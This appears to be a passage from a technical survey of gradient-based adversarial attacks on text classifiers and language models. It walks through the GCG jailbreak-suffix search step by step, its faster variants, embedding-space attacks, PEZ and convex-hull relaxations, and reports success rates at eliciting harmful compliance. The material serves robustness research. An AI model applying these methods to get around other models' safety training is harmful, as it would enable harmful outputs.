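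*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) compares a classifier's accuracy under a heuristic attack with its accuracy under exhaustive search and its verified accuracy, the share of examples that are both correct and certified. Exhaustive search gives the true figure, which is at least the verified accuracy and at most the accuracy under attack. For one short sentence, the exhaustive search covers 2,951 versions with up to three typos, where each typo replaces a character with one from a neighbouring key.

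In adversarial training, looseness affects the model itself, because the model is also trained to behave well on inputs that no text can produce, such as a sum of exactly 13. If training makes the maximum over $C$ low, the worst case over real texts must also be low. But a model of limited size may lose accuracy on real text as a result of training on the relaxed set.

The loss of accuracy isn't always large. Huang and colleagues trained small convolutional networks to minimise an upper bound on the worst-case loss and reported little change in accuracy on unaltered text. Jia and colleagues found that minimising such a bound also made it much tighter, so its looseness on an ordinarily trained network may be a poor guide to its looseness after robust training.

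## Choosing token swaps by gradient

An attacker can also search over real texts without solving a relaxed problem, using gradients only to predict which single-token swap will raise the attack objective. The best-known method of this kind is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. The predictions are often badly wrong, so GCG tests them by running the model.

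### The first-order estimate

Suppose position $i$ holds a token with embedding $e_i$, and the attacker considers replacing it with token $v$, whose embedding is $e_v$. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the attack objective $f$ with respect to the embedding at that position. If $f$ were a straight line between the two embeddings, the swap would change it by

$$f(e_v) - f(e_i) \approx g_i \cdot (e_v - e_i).$$

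Take the four-word vocabulary from earlier, in which "movie" has the embedding (0.9, 0.4) and the gradient of the loss there is (−0.5, 0.2). The estimates are:

| Replacement for "movie" | Difference of embeddings | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| film | (0.1, −0.2) | −0.09 |
| plot | (−0.8, 0.6) | +0.52 |
| dull | (−1.7, −0.1) | +0.83 |

An attacker who wants a higher loss would try "dull". This calculation always leads to a real word, unlike the small step that rounding to the nearest word undid.

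The estimates take little compute because a single backward pass gives the gradient at every position. *Make Text Unlearnable* (Li, Liu and Gao, 2023) then multiplies these gradients by the embedding matrix, which gives $g_i \cdot e_v$ for every position and every token at once. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000, this covers about 640,000 swaps, each of which would need its own run of the model to test directly.

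The number $g_i \cdot e_v$ is the derivative of the objective with respect to entry $v$ of the one-hot vector, which is why many papers describe the method in terms of one-hot gradients. The other term, $g_i \cdot e_i$, is the same for every replacement at one position, so it doesn't affect the ranking within that position, but it matters when comparing swaps at different positions. Suppose the current token has the value 5 and its best replacement 6, while at another position the values are 0 and 3. The second swap has the larger estimated gain, 3 rather than 1, even though its replacement has the lower value. Li and colleagues rank swaps across all positions, but their printed formula omits this term.

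### Overshooting

The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same all the way to the new token. Suppose an embedding is a single number $e$, the score is $4e - e^2$, and the current token is at $e = 0$, where the slope is 4. Three other tokens are available:

| Token at | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | +3 |
| 3 | +12 | +3 |
| 5 | +20 | −5 |

The estimate ranks the only harmful swap first. The estimate's error is $e^2$, which grows from 1 to 9 to 25 as the tokens get farther away, while the predicted gain grows only in proportion to the distance. Projected gradient descent on images avoids such errors by taking small steps, but a token swap has to cover the whole distance in one step.

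### From HotFlip to GCG

HotFlip (2017) applied the estimate to swaps of single characters, which Ebrahimi and colleagues call flips. It treats an insertion or a deletion as a series of flips, because every later character in the word shifts by one place. To make several changes, it uses a beam search that adds up the estimated gains and recomputes the gradient after each flip. For a 200-character text, an alphabet of 70 characters, 20 changes and a beam of 10 candidates, this search takes about 200 forward and 200 backward passes. A beam search that tested every flip would need about 2.8 million forward passes.

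With a beam of 10 and at most a tenth of the characters changed, HotFlip made a news classifier mislabel more than 90% of the stories with at least 90% confidence. Swapping words in film reviews worked far less well. Under strict limits on which words could replace each other, Ebrahimi and colleagues found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, or 2% of the reviews the classifier had labelled correctly. The limits may explain this better than the gradient estimate does, since tighter limits also made TextFooler's success rate fall sharply.

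After adversarial training with HotFlip, the test-time attacker succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 87% after training on small perturbations of the embeddings and 96% after training on random character changes. However, the attacker used the same kind of flips as HotFlip's training examples, which gives HotFlip an advantage in this comparison.

In 2019, Wallace and colleagues used the estimate to find universal triggers, short token sequences that cause errors on many different inputs. They averaged the gradient over a batch of inputs, so the estimate predicted a swap's average effect across the batch. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020), triggers made sentiment classifiers give a chosen wrong label and reading-comprehension models give a chosen answer. The survey also reports that the triggers worked on models other than the one used to find them.

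AutoPrompt, which Shin and colleagues published in 2020, uses the same kind of search to write prompts that get a language model to perform a task. At each step it picks one position, shortlists the tokens with the best estimates for that position, runs the model with each one, and keeps the best.

ARCA (Jones et al., 2023) goes through the positions in turn. At each one, it improves the estimate by averaging the gradients computed with several random tokens in that position, instead of using only the current token's gradient. In the one-dimensional example, the slopes at 1, 3 and 5 are 2, −2 and −6, which average −2. Ranking by this average puts the token at 1 first and the harmful token at 5 last.

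GCG differs from AutoPrompt mainly in considering all positions at every step. Zou and colleagues call this difference seemingly minor but found that it had a large effect.

### GCG step by step

GCG starts from an arbitrary suffix, such as a row of exclamation marks, and repeats these steps:

1. Run the model forward and backward once to get the gradient at every suffix position.
2. At each position, shortlist the $k$ tokens with the highest $g_i \cdot e_v$.
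3. Create $B$ candidate suffixes. For each one, pick a position at random and replace its token with a random one from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on every candidate and compute its true objective.
5. Make the best candidate the new suffix.

Zou and colleagues used 20 suffix tokens, $k = 256$, $B = 512$ and 500 steps. The shortlists contain 5,120 swaps, and GCG tests about a tenth of them at each step. Over 500 steps, it runs 256,000 forward passes to test candidates and only 500 backward passes. The published algorithm adopts the best candidate without comparing it with the current suffix, so the objective can fall when every candidate is worse. Implementations discard candidates whose tokens change when decoded and re-encoded, as *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes.

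The same procedure can search for one suffix that works on several prompts or models by summing their gradients and losses. The models can have different embeddings if they share a tokenizer, because each one-hot gradient has one entry per vocabulary token.

One task in the original experiments was to make a model write an exact string, with a prompt of 20 free tokens. The test used 100 strings from a collection in which the average length was 16 tokens. Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt and two methods that optimise continuous variables, GBDA and PEZ. GBDA, by Guo and colleagues, adjusts token probabilities, while PEZ adjusts embeddings and projects them onto real tokens.

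| Method | Exact strings from Vicuna-7B | Exact strings from Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% |
| GCG | 88% | 57% |

These results made GCG the standard method, but the table doesn't compare the methods at equal compute. GBDA and PEZ each optimised 16 sequences for 500 steps, or 8,000 forward and backward passes. AutoPrompt had the same settings as GCG, but a shortlist of 256 tokens at one position allows only 256 different swaps. If AutoPrompt tested 512 candidates from that shortlist, at least half of those runs were repeats, so part of GCG's advantage may come from wasting fewer runs.

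GCG also works on harmless targets. In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) ran it for 1,000 steps on 200 opening sentences from Wikipedia articles, 200 news headlines and 200 first sentences of corporate emails. Vicuna-7B exactly reproduced 66% of the Wikipedia sentences, 40% of the headlines and 35% of the email sentences, while Llama-2-7B-Chat reproduced 40%, 29% and 20%. When a set of toxic sentences was also counted, the success rate on Vicuna fell from 91% for targets of up to 10 tokens to below 20% for those of more than 22.

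A failure could mean that no suffix works or that GCG didn't find one. When Cherepanova and Zou lengthened the suffix from 20 to 30 tokens, the success rate for Wikipedia sentences on Llama rose from 40% to 67%. Some targets may therefore have no 20-token solution, but extra positions can also make a solution easier to find.

### How good the estimate is

Li and colleagues compared the predicted and actual changes in loss from token swaps for a small film-review classifier. They looked for swaps that lower the loss because they wanted to alter training texts so that models learn nothing useful from them.

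| Classifier | Loss before | Loss after | Actual change | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.6931 | 0.6833 | −0.0098 | −0.0004 |
| Trained, first example | 0.4457 | 0.0782 | −0.3675 | −0.0012 |
| Trained, second example | 0.4905 | 0.0714 | −0.4191 | −0.0379 |

The direction was right in all three cases, and they report that this held throughout their experiments. But the estimates were too small by factors of about 25, 300 and 11. Because these factors differ so much, the estimate can easily rank a weak swap above a strong one, whereas a constant factor wouldn't change the ranking.

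*Faster-GCG* (2024) compared the gradient's ranking of token swaps with their ranking by true loss, using 640 samples from an attack on a language model. The correlation was 0.044, where 1 means identical rankings and values near 0 mean unrelated ones. Adding a penalty for tokens far from the current one raised it to 0.285. This fits the one-dimensional example, where the gradient estimate fails because it favours distant tokens. Subtracting 5 points per unit of distance in that example changes the predictions from 4, 12 and 20 to −1, −3 and −5, which puts the harmful swap last.

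Gradient estimates can help find the best swaps even when their overall correlation with the swaps' true effects is low. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, tested this while searching for prompts that strongly activate a given internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, a harmless objective. For 50 features, they revisited earlier GCG runs and tested new swaps drawn from the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates. Tokens near the top of this list were hardly more likely to help than those near the bottom, but the largest gains were concentrated at the top.

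They also drew tokens from the language model's own predictions, without using the gradient. Many of the helpful swaps ranked very poorly by gradient, and the worst-ranked of these tokens were mostly punctuation and formatting. GCG would rarely shortlist such tokens, however much they helped.

Lei and colleagues' experiments show what happens when an attack relies on the estimate alone. Against a convolutional classifier, they compared greedy search with two other ways of choosing word swaps. The gradient method picks the substitutes with the best estimates. Their own combined method finds the five words where the gradient is longest, tests combinations of substitutes for them on the classifier, and keeps the best. With at most 5% of the words changed, the success rates were:

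| Method | News | Emails | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient only | 9.9% | 0.9% | 4.2% |
| Greedy | 26.2% | 5.1% | 12.7% |
| Combined | 39.7% | 12.9% | 20.7% |

The gradient method still performed poorly when more changes were allowed. With 20% of the words changed, it succeeded on 12.8% of the news stories, compared with 28.4% for greedy search and 45.4% for the combined method. It was the fastest on news, but the combined method took only a fifth to a third as long as greedy search.

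The combined method uses the gradient only to choose which positions to change. The gradient's length measures how sensitive the score is to a word's embedding, but not whether any permitted substitute lies in a useful direction, so the method has to run the classifier on the substitutes to find out. Testing several words together can also find swaps that help only in combination, such as those that turn "hit the pail" into "kicked the bucket".

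Some of its lead over greedy search comes from an unusual choice by Lei and colleagues, who left dropout on during the attack, so the classifier's score varied randomly from run to run. They note that this noise can hide the gain from one swap, whereas a change of five words is easier to detect. The lead could be smaller against a classifier without dropout.

### Why a poor estimate is enough for GCG

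GCG uses the estimate only to shortlist swaps, then chooses among them by computing the true objective. Suppose that one in a thousand of all possible swaps would help, but one in a hundred of the shortlisted swaps would. A random sample of 512 swaps from the whole vocabulary would then include at least one helpful swap about 40% of the time, compared with more than 99% of the time for 512 from the shortlist. The estimate can therefore make the search much more efficient even if it is wrong about nearly every individual token.

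The one-dimensional example shows why the shortlist must be long enough. GCG gains 3 points if the shortlist holds all three tokens, but loses 5 points if it holds only the token at 5, because GCG then has nothing to compare that token with. A longer shortlist makes this error less likely but also contains more useless swaps.

GCG can still get stuck even though it tests candidates. When Cardoso and colleagues ran it repeatedly from the same starting prompt, varying only the random choices of swaps, the final activations typically differed by 20% of the highest activation they had recorded for the feature. Projected gradient descent on images is much more consistent from run to run, so a single GCG run is weaker evidence about the worst input than a single run on an image.

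### Better shortlists

GCG shortlists tokens separately at each position and chooses positions at random, so it never uses the term $g_i \cdot e_i$. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) found that this discards information. Over 1,000 steps of GCG, the swaps that reduced the loss the most usually replaced tokens whose own gradient entry was positive, so the paper proposes changing only those tokens.

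The first-order estimate explains the pattern. The gradient here is that of the loss, which the attacker wants to lower. If the current token's entry is 2 and the best replacement's is −1, the predicted change in loss is −3. If the current token's entry is −2, the predicted change for the same replacement is +1, so it is probably not worth trying.

*TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses another weakness. The product $g_i \cdot (e_v - e_i)$ can be large because the new token lies in the direction of the gradient, or merely because it is far away. Suppose the gradient of the objective is (1, 0), and two tokens differ from the current one by (3, 4) and (2, 0.5). Their estimated gains are 3 and 2, so GCG ranks the first higher, even though it moves mostly sideways. Its cosine with the gradient is 0.6, compared with 0.97 for the second.

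TAO-Attack therefore shortlists tokens by cosine alone. It then samples candidates from this list, is more likely to pick those with a larger estimated gain, and runs the model on them as GCG does. Xu and colleagues report that this rule raised success rates and reduced the number of steps when they tested it separately. Their overall results don't isolate its effect, because TAO-Attack also uses a different objective. The attack succeeded on all the test prompts for three models, but so did an earlier variant of GCG.

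Separating direction from distance doesn't prevent overshooting. In the one-dimensional example, all three tokens lie in the direction of the gradient, so each has a cosine of 1. The second stage then gives the highest probability to the token at 5, the harmful one. The distance penalty in *Faster-GCG* addresses overshooting more directly.

### Cheaper steps

GCG spends most of its time testing candidates. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) shifts most of this testing to a small draft model, GPT-2. The draft model scores all 512 candidates, while the target model scores a small random sample of them, the probe set. If the two models rank the probe set similarly, the target model tests only a few of the candidates the draft model ranked highest; otherwise it tests more.

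The target model tests $(1-\alpha)B/R$ favourites in addition to the probe set, where $\alpha$ is the agreement score and $R$ is a fixed reduction factor. For $\alpha = 0.5$, $B = 512$ and $R = 8$, that is 32 favourites. Under Zhao and colleagues' formula, the score is 0 when the rankings are exactly reversed and about 0.5 when they are unrelated, although the paper describes 0 as no agreement. A useless draft model would therefore still eliminate most of the candidates in this example.

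On the exact-string task with Llama-2-7B-Chat, probe sampling cut the time per step from 8.9 to 2.2 seconds and raised the success rate from 57% to 69%. The higher success rate is surprising, since probe sampling tests fewer candidates on the target model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the extra randomness keeps the greedy search from settling too early, which would fit the spread between GCG runs that Cardoso and colleagues observed. The success rate also depends on the draft model. In a separate test on getting Llama to comply with harmful requests, it was 69% for plain GCG, 85% with GPT-2 as the draft model and 57% with Flan-T5.

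*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the backward pass with a linear formula fitted to predict the gradient. The formula's input is the hidden state at an intermediate layer, the vector of internal values that a language model computes at each position during a forward pass. GCG then uses the predicted gradients to shortlist swaps, but still uses the true loss to choose which one to keep.

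On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing models, the success rates hardly changed:

| Model | Computed gradient | Predicted gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 17.2% | 19.4% |

The attack processed 1.5 to 3 times as many prompts per second. A speedup this large is possible only if each step tests few candidates, because removing one backward pass would barely reduce the time of a step that runs GCG's usual 512 forward passes.

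The similar success rates suggest that GCG doesn't need an accurate gradient, but they don't show how much the gradient helps. Ciosek and colleagues compare their method with random suffixes, which rarely work. They don't test a version of GCG that draws its candidates at random and keeps the best, which would separate the effect of the gradient from the effect of testing candidates.

The prediction formula is also hard to use in adversarial training. It applies only to the model and kind of prompts it was fitted to, and Ciosek and colleagues note that updating the model may require fitting it again. In one of their experiments with perturbed embeddings, fitting took about three to four minutes, and the formula had to be used on 1,280 to 2,113 attacked prompts before it saved that much time. Adversarial training updates the model after every small batch, so the formula could become outdated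 long before then.

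## Free movement in embedding space

GCG uses gradients to choose among real tokens. An attacker can instead follow the gradient directly and move each embedding to a point that matches no token. This is the loosest approximation in use. A soft token must be a weighted average of real embeddings, but a free embedding can be any vector, though some attacks keep it within a small ball around the original embedding.

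The search takes few model runs, which makes it attractive for adversarial training. But a small ball around the original embeddings may contain no other text, and a vector far from every token may have an effect that no text reproduces.

### Origins and cost

Miyato and colleagues introduced the method in 2016 to train text classifiers. They joined a text's embeddings into one long vector and moved it by a single step of length $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest:

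$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}, \qquad g = \nabla_e L$$

For the one-word text "movie" in the four-word vocabulary, the gradient is (−0.5, 0.2), which has length 0.54. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the step is (−0.093, 0.037) and should raise the loss by about 0.054. A model could make such a step negligible by learning very long embeddings, so Miyato and colleagues rescaled every coordinate to have variance 1 over the training text.

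On IMDB film reviews, training on these perturbations cut the error rate from 7.39% to 6.21%, while random perturbations cut it only to 7.20%. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient and barely changes the loss. Miyato and colleagues used the method for regularisation, making the classifier smoother so that it does better on ordinary text. They did not present it as a defence, because the perturbed embedding matches no word and an attacker presumably can't reach the embedding layer.

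*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) used several steps of projected gradient descent instead of one. Each backward pass that computes the gradient for the embeddings can also compute the gradient for the model's parameters with almost no extra computation. Ordinary adversarial training discards the parameter gradients from the intermediate steps, but FreeLB averages them and updates the parameters once at the end. With two or three steps on most tasks, it raised BERT's score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4.

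A few passes take little compute compared with a discrete attack, but they still multiply the compute needed for training. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition entry whose developers dropped FreeLB when they moved to a larger model because of the repeated passes.

The same idea later spread to language models that write text. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) replaces the search over suffixes with a search within a ball around each token embedding of the prompt, because the discrete search takes too much compute for training. Fu and Wang also apply the radius to each token separately. This allows more movement than applying the same radius to the whole input. If each of 100 tokens may move by $\varepsilon$, the vector that joins their embeddings can move by $10\varepsilon$.

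Gradient search seems to work well inside a small ball. Zhu and colleagues restarted it from 100 random points in a ball whose radius was 1% of the length of the joined vector, and it reached almost the same loss each time. But the worst point in the ball may have little to do with the worst text.

### A ball with no other text in it

In the four-word vocabulary, the word closest to "movie" is "film", at a distance of 0.22, so a ball of radius 0.1 around "movie" contains no other word. Every point in the ball also rounds back to "movie", because a point can round to another word only if the perturbation covers at least half the distance to that word, and half the distance to "film" is 0.11.

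As the radius grows, words enter the ball in order of distance, regardless of how much they would raise the loss. At a radius of 0.25, the ball includes "film", which would lower the loss according to the gradient. The ball doesn't include "dull", the most promising swap, until the radius reaches 1.7, and by then it contains the whole vocabulary.

Real models show the same mismatch. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured the distance from each of the 30,522 token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT, to its nearest neighbour, taking distance as the largest difference in any coordinate. The median was 0.106 and the minimum 0.030, while the paper's perturbation radii were 0.001 to 0.002. Even the largest radius covers only about a fifteenth of the distance between the closest pair of tokens. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained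 State Space Models* (2026) reports that its radius of 0.0001 is well below the average distance between a word and the same word with a letter missing, though only for a toy model.

Both papers use these radii to certify models, but the radii used for training can be larger. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) trained GPT-2 Small with a ten-step attack that could move each token by 5% to 10% of the average embedding length. Even at 10%, one embedding of average length is within reach of another only if their cosine similarity is at least 0.995.

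Miyato and colleagues limited the attack on their film-review classifier to a perturbation of length about 5 for a whole review. After their rescaling, a typical embedding of 256 numbers has a length of about 16. If the embeddings of "good" and "bad" have that length, the cosine distance measured after adversarial training implies that they are about 15 apart. Even if the whole perturbation went into one word, it could move "good" only a third of the way to "bad".

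Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, tested whether adversarial perturbations to embeddings correspond to different tokens. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on six tasks in succession, using small embedding perturbations to keep later training from disrupting what the model had learned. They then applied one gradient step with a radius of 0.1 for the whole input and replaced each perturbed embedding with the token of highest cosine similarity. No token changed on any of the six tasks. The original token's cosine similarity always exceeded that of the next closest token by at least 0.073.

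The average movement per token was tiny, from 0.0075 on short tweets to 0.0013 on long news articles, where more tokens share the budget. The test used only one radius and one step, so a stronger attack might change some tokens.

Zhu and colleagues call their embedding attacker "strictly stronger" than one who edits text, because it can make changes that no text can. Being strictly stronger also requires the ball of allowed perturbations to contain every text the other attacker could write. If the ball is too small for that, each attacker can reach inputs that the other can't. The ball then isn't a relaxation in the strict sense, and the highest loss inside it isn't a guaranteed upper bound on the loss over real edits.

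Training on the ball can still help against text attacks. To first order, the worst loss in the ball is $L + \varepsilon\lVert g\rVert$, so the training penalises large gradients. A flatter loss also reduces the effect of a token swap, provided it stays flat all the way to the new token. In BERT-tiny, the new token is typically 50 to 100 times as far away as the edge of the ball.

Evidence that training on embedding perturbations protects against text attacks is modest. In the HotFlip experiments, it protected the classifier much less than training on real character flips. Liu, Yu and colleagues report that their perturbations raised the model's average score under five attacks from 37.5 to 43.2, but four of the five perturb embeddings and only one edits text. *MixAT* (2025) combines continuous and discrete attacks in training.

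### Vectors that no token matches

Without a radius, the attacker can reach any vector, including the embedding of every real token. *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024) optimises all the attack embeddings at once with no bound on their size. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023), which uses the same kind of search, notes that the resulting embeddings lie outside the range of the model's normal inputs and don't correspond to any words. They also can't be transferred directly to another model, because its embedding space is different.

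A free vector can carry far more information than a token. Choosing one of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens takes about 15 bits, while an embedding of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits. Even a twenty-token suffix carries only about 300 bits. So real tokens can't reproduce every input a free vector can encode, but some token might still have the effect an attacker wants.

In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) optimised one free vector, placed before a maths problem, to make certain words more probable in the model's reasoning. When they replaced the vector with the token whose embedding was nearest, the attack loss typically returned to its level before the optimisation.

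To find out why, they optimised two vectors separately and measured the loss at points on the straight line between them. The loss stayed low near both ends, so each vector could be moved slightly without raising it much. After rounding to the nearest token, the loss was high along the entire line, including the ends. The nearest token was farther away than the vectors could be moved while keeping the loss low.

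Zhang and colleagues then tried to widen this tolerance by adding random noise during the optimisation. The search converged even when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, ten times that of the numbers in the real embeddings, but rounding still ruined the result. This may be because an unbounded vector can withstand noise by growing longer, which takes it farther from every token. Rounding every 300 steps didn't help either. The loss jumped each time and the jumps didn't shrink, so the search wasn't settling near a usable token.

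These experiments measure rounding loss, not the relaxation gap. They show that the nearest tokens failed, but they leave open whether another token might have worked. If only one position is free, running the model with each vocabulary token in that position would settle the question.

### Nearest in distance, not in effect

Nearest-token projection gives every direction in embedding space equal weight, even though the model is more sensitive to some directions than to others. Suppose an attack is maximising an objective and the optimised vector is at (0, 0). The objective falls by 10 for each unit of movement along the first coordinate but doesn't depend on the second. One token lies at (0.3, 0) and another at (0, 0.5). Projection picks the first token because it is nearer, which lowers the objective by 3, although the second would leave it unchanged.

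The nearest token can also be an antonym, as with GloVe vectors. In the ordinary classifier trained by Miyato and colleagues, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", but it dropped to nineteenth after adversarial training. Changing the distance measure may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues also tried cosine similarity and the sum of absolute differences, and neither preserved the attack.

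One remedy is to round to the nearest tokens before every evaluation. In *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models*, Maus, Wong and colleagues (2023) search over continuous vectors but score only the rounded tokens, so every score belongs to a real prompt. Rounding makes the objective flat almost everywhere, because a small movement usually leaves the tokens and the score unchanged. The gradient in these flat regions is zero, so they use search methods that don't need one. One of these methods uses a basic step size of a tenth of the average distance between embeddings.

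### PEZ: a gradient from the rounded point

A gradient method that rounds after every step can stall. If a small step from "movie" rounds back to "movie", the next step only repeats it. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, avoid this with PEZ, which keeps a continuous copy of the prompt and never overwrites it with the rounded one. Each step has three parts:

1. Round the continuous prompt to the nearest tokens.
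2. Run the model on those tokens and compute the gradient there.
3. Apply that gradient to the continuous prompt.

PEZ normally lowers a loss, so an attacker who wants to raise one reverses the sign of the update. Starting from "movie", with steps of 0.1 times the gradient, the first ten steps all use the gradient (−0.5, 0.2), because the continuous copy still rounds to "movie" each time. These steps add up, and after the tenth the copy is at (0.4, 0.6), which is 0.50 from "plot" and 0.54 from "movie", so PEZ switches to "plot". The first-order estimate ranked "dull" above "plot", but PEZ switches to whichever token first becomes nearest.

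PEZ runs the model only on real tokens, so it can't exploit vectors that no text produces. However, it computes the gradient at one point and applies it to another that may be far away, and the next token isn't guaranteed to be better. Because the last prompt may not be the best, *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) runs PEZ for 3,000 steps and returns the highest-scoring prompt.

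Wen and colleagues tested PEZ on a harmless task, finding three tokens that help GPT-2 Large sort news stories into four topics. They compared it with a soft prompt, which consists of free embeddings and needs no rounding:

| Prompt | Accuracy, two training examples per topic | Accuracy, four training examples per topic |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template only | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| PEZ with a fluency penalty | 70.9% | 74.2% |
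| Soft prompt | 74.9% | 79.9% |

PEZ achieved about three quarters of the soft prompt's improvement, but keeping a continuous copy doesn't always help. On film reviews, PEZ reached about 88.1%, while two methods that round after every step reached 87.6% and 88.3%. The soft prompt reached 93.4%.

PEZ failed completely in the exact-string test where GCG did well. Many prompts can improve a classifier's accuracy somewhat, but few will make a model write one particular string, so small errors in the choice of tokens matter more in this test.

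### A pull toward the average embedding

Jacob Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, round only at the end but try to keep the free vectors closer to real tokens. They minimise the attack loss plus a penalty,

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \lVert z_i - \bar e\rVert^2,$$

where $z_i$ is the free vector at position $i$ of an $m$-token suffix and $\bar e$ is the average of all token embeddings. The printed algorithm adds the gradient of this total, which would raise it, but the formula in the text correctly subtracts the gradient.

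The penalty limits how far a vector can drift but doesn't pull it toward any particular token. In the four-word vocabulary, the average is (0.3, 0.475), and the nearest word, "plot", is 0.56 away. Suppose there are many dimensions and all tokens lie at distance $R$ from the average, in directions nearly perpendicular to one another. A free vector at distance $10R$ from the average, in a direction perpendicular to all of these, is about $10R$ from every token. Pulling it all the way to the average still leaves it $R$ from every token.

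Jacob Chacko and colleagues argue that most embeddings cluster near the average because the coordinates of the average are close to zero. That doesn't follow, since (10, 0) and (−10, 0) average to zero but are both far from it. The penalty can still help if free vectors would otherwise grow much longer than real embeddings.

In tests by Jacob Chacko and colleagues on five models, the rounded suffixes succeeded on 31.5% to 60.5% of 200 harmful requests under the stricter of two scoring thresholds, compared with 5% to 24.5% for the unpenalised search from *Soft Prompt Threats*. The penalty may not account for the whole difference, because they also added slight noise to the starting vectors, capped the size of the gradients and adjusted the step size during the search. In *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) avoid rounding by searching over real tokens, arguing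 that rounding at the end discards the precision gained during continuous optimisation.

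## Convex hulls of substitution sets

If the attacker has a fixed list of substitutes for a word, one can build the relaxation from that list rather than from a ball around the word's embedding, which matches the actual substitutes poorly. The usual choice is the convex hull of the listed words' embeddings, which is the set of all their weighted averages.

### From one word to a whole text

Suppose the original word has the embedding (0, 0) and its two substitutes have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their hull is the triangle with these three corners. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give the point (0.3, 0.2). In general, if $e_v$ is the embedding of word $v$, the hull at position $i$ is

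$$\mathrm{conv}\,S(x,i) = \Big\{\sum_{v \in S(x,i)} w_v\, e_v \;:\; w_v \ge 0,\ \sum_v w_v = 1\Big\}.$$

Each position in a text has its own hull, and the attacker picks one point from each. With twenty positions and nine options each, 180 weights specify a point in a set with $9^{20}$ corners, one for each allowed text. This set, the product of the hulls, is the smallest convex set that contains all these texts, because if each text gets a weight equal to the product of its words' weights, the weighted average of the texts is the point the attacker picked.

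If the attacker may change only a few words, the product is larger than necessary because it still contains texts in which every word has been changed.

### Hull, box and ball

The triangle has an area of 0.5. The smallest axis-aligned box around it has an area of 1, and its extra corner, (1, 1), takes one coordinate from each substitute. A ball centred on the original word needs a radius of 1 to reach the substitutes, so its area is about 3.14. It contains (−1, 0), which lies in the opposite direction from a substitute.

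Real embeddings usually have far more dimensions than a word has substitutes. A word and its eight substitutes are nine points, so their convex hull has at most eight dimensions and no volume in a 300-dimensional space. The ball has all 300 dimensions, and so does the box unless all nine words have the same value in some coordinate. Comparing volumes is therefore uninformative, but comparing distances is still useful. If the substitutes lie at distance 1 from the original word in random directions, no point of the hull is more than 1 away from it. The farthest corner of the box, which combines the most extreme value of every coordinate, is about 1.9 away.

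The box also depends on the orientation of the axes. For a word at (0, 0) with one substitute at (1, 0), the hull and the box are both the line segment between them. Rotating the embeddings by 45 degrees moves the substitute to (0.71, 0.71). The hull is still a line segment, but the box becomes a square with an area of 0.5.

### Is the smallest convex set the best one?

In *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) argue for the convex hull because it meets three requirements. The set should contain every substitute, so that training covers every attack. It should otherwise be as small as possible, because a loose set produces needlessly difficult inputs that interfere with learning. It should also be continuous and convex, so that gradient-based methods can search it efficiently. They consider the hull the "theoretical optimum" because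 it is the smallest convex set that contains all the substitutes.

Any convex set that contains all the substitutes also contains their convex hull. For a fixed model, the hull's relaxation gap is therefore never larger than that of a box or ball that contains every substitute.

The gap can still be large. If the loss is $1 - 2d^2$, where $d$ is the distance from (0.5, 0.5), it is 0 at all three words in the example but 1 at the point halfway between the substitutes. The hull is exact for convex losses, but this one is concave.

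Requiring convexity also has limited benefit, because it doesn't stop a gradient search from ending at a poor local maximum. The hull is the best choice only among convex sets, and smaller sets are available without that requirement. For example, the two line segments that join the original word to its substitutes contain all three words and are easy to search. They exclude the point halfway between the substitutes, and the highest loss on them is 0.5, half the hull's maximum.

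### Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination

Dong and colleagues search the hull with a method they call Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC). It gives every option $j$ at position $i$ an unrestricted number $\hat w_{ij}$ and turns these numbers into weights with a softmax:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\hat w_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(\hat w_{ik})}$$

The weights are always positive and sum to 1, so the search never leaves the hull and needs no projection. For a text with $n$ positions, the inner search maximises

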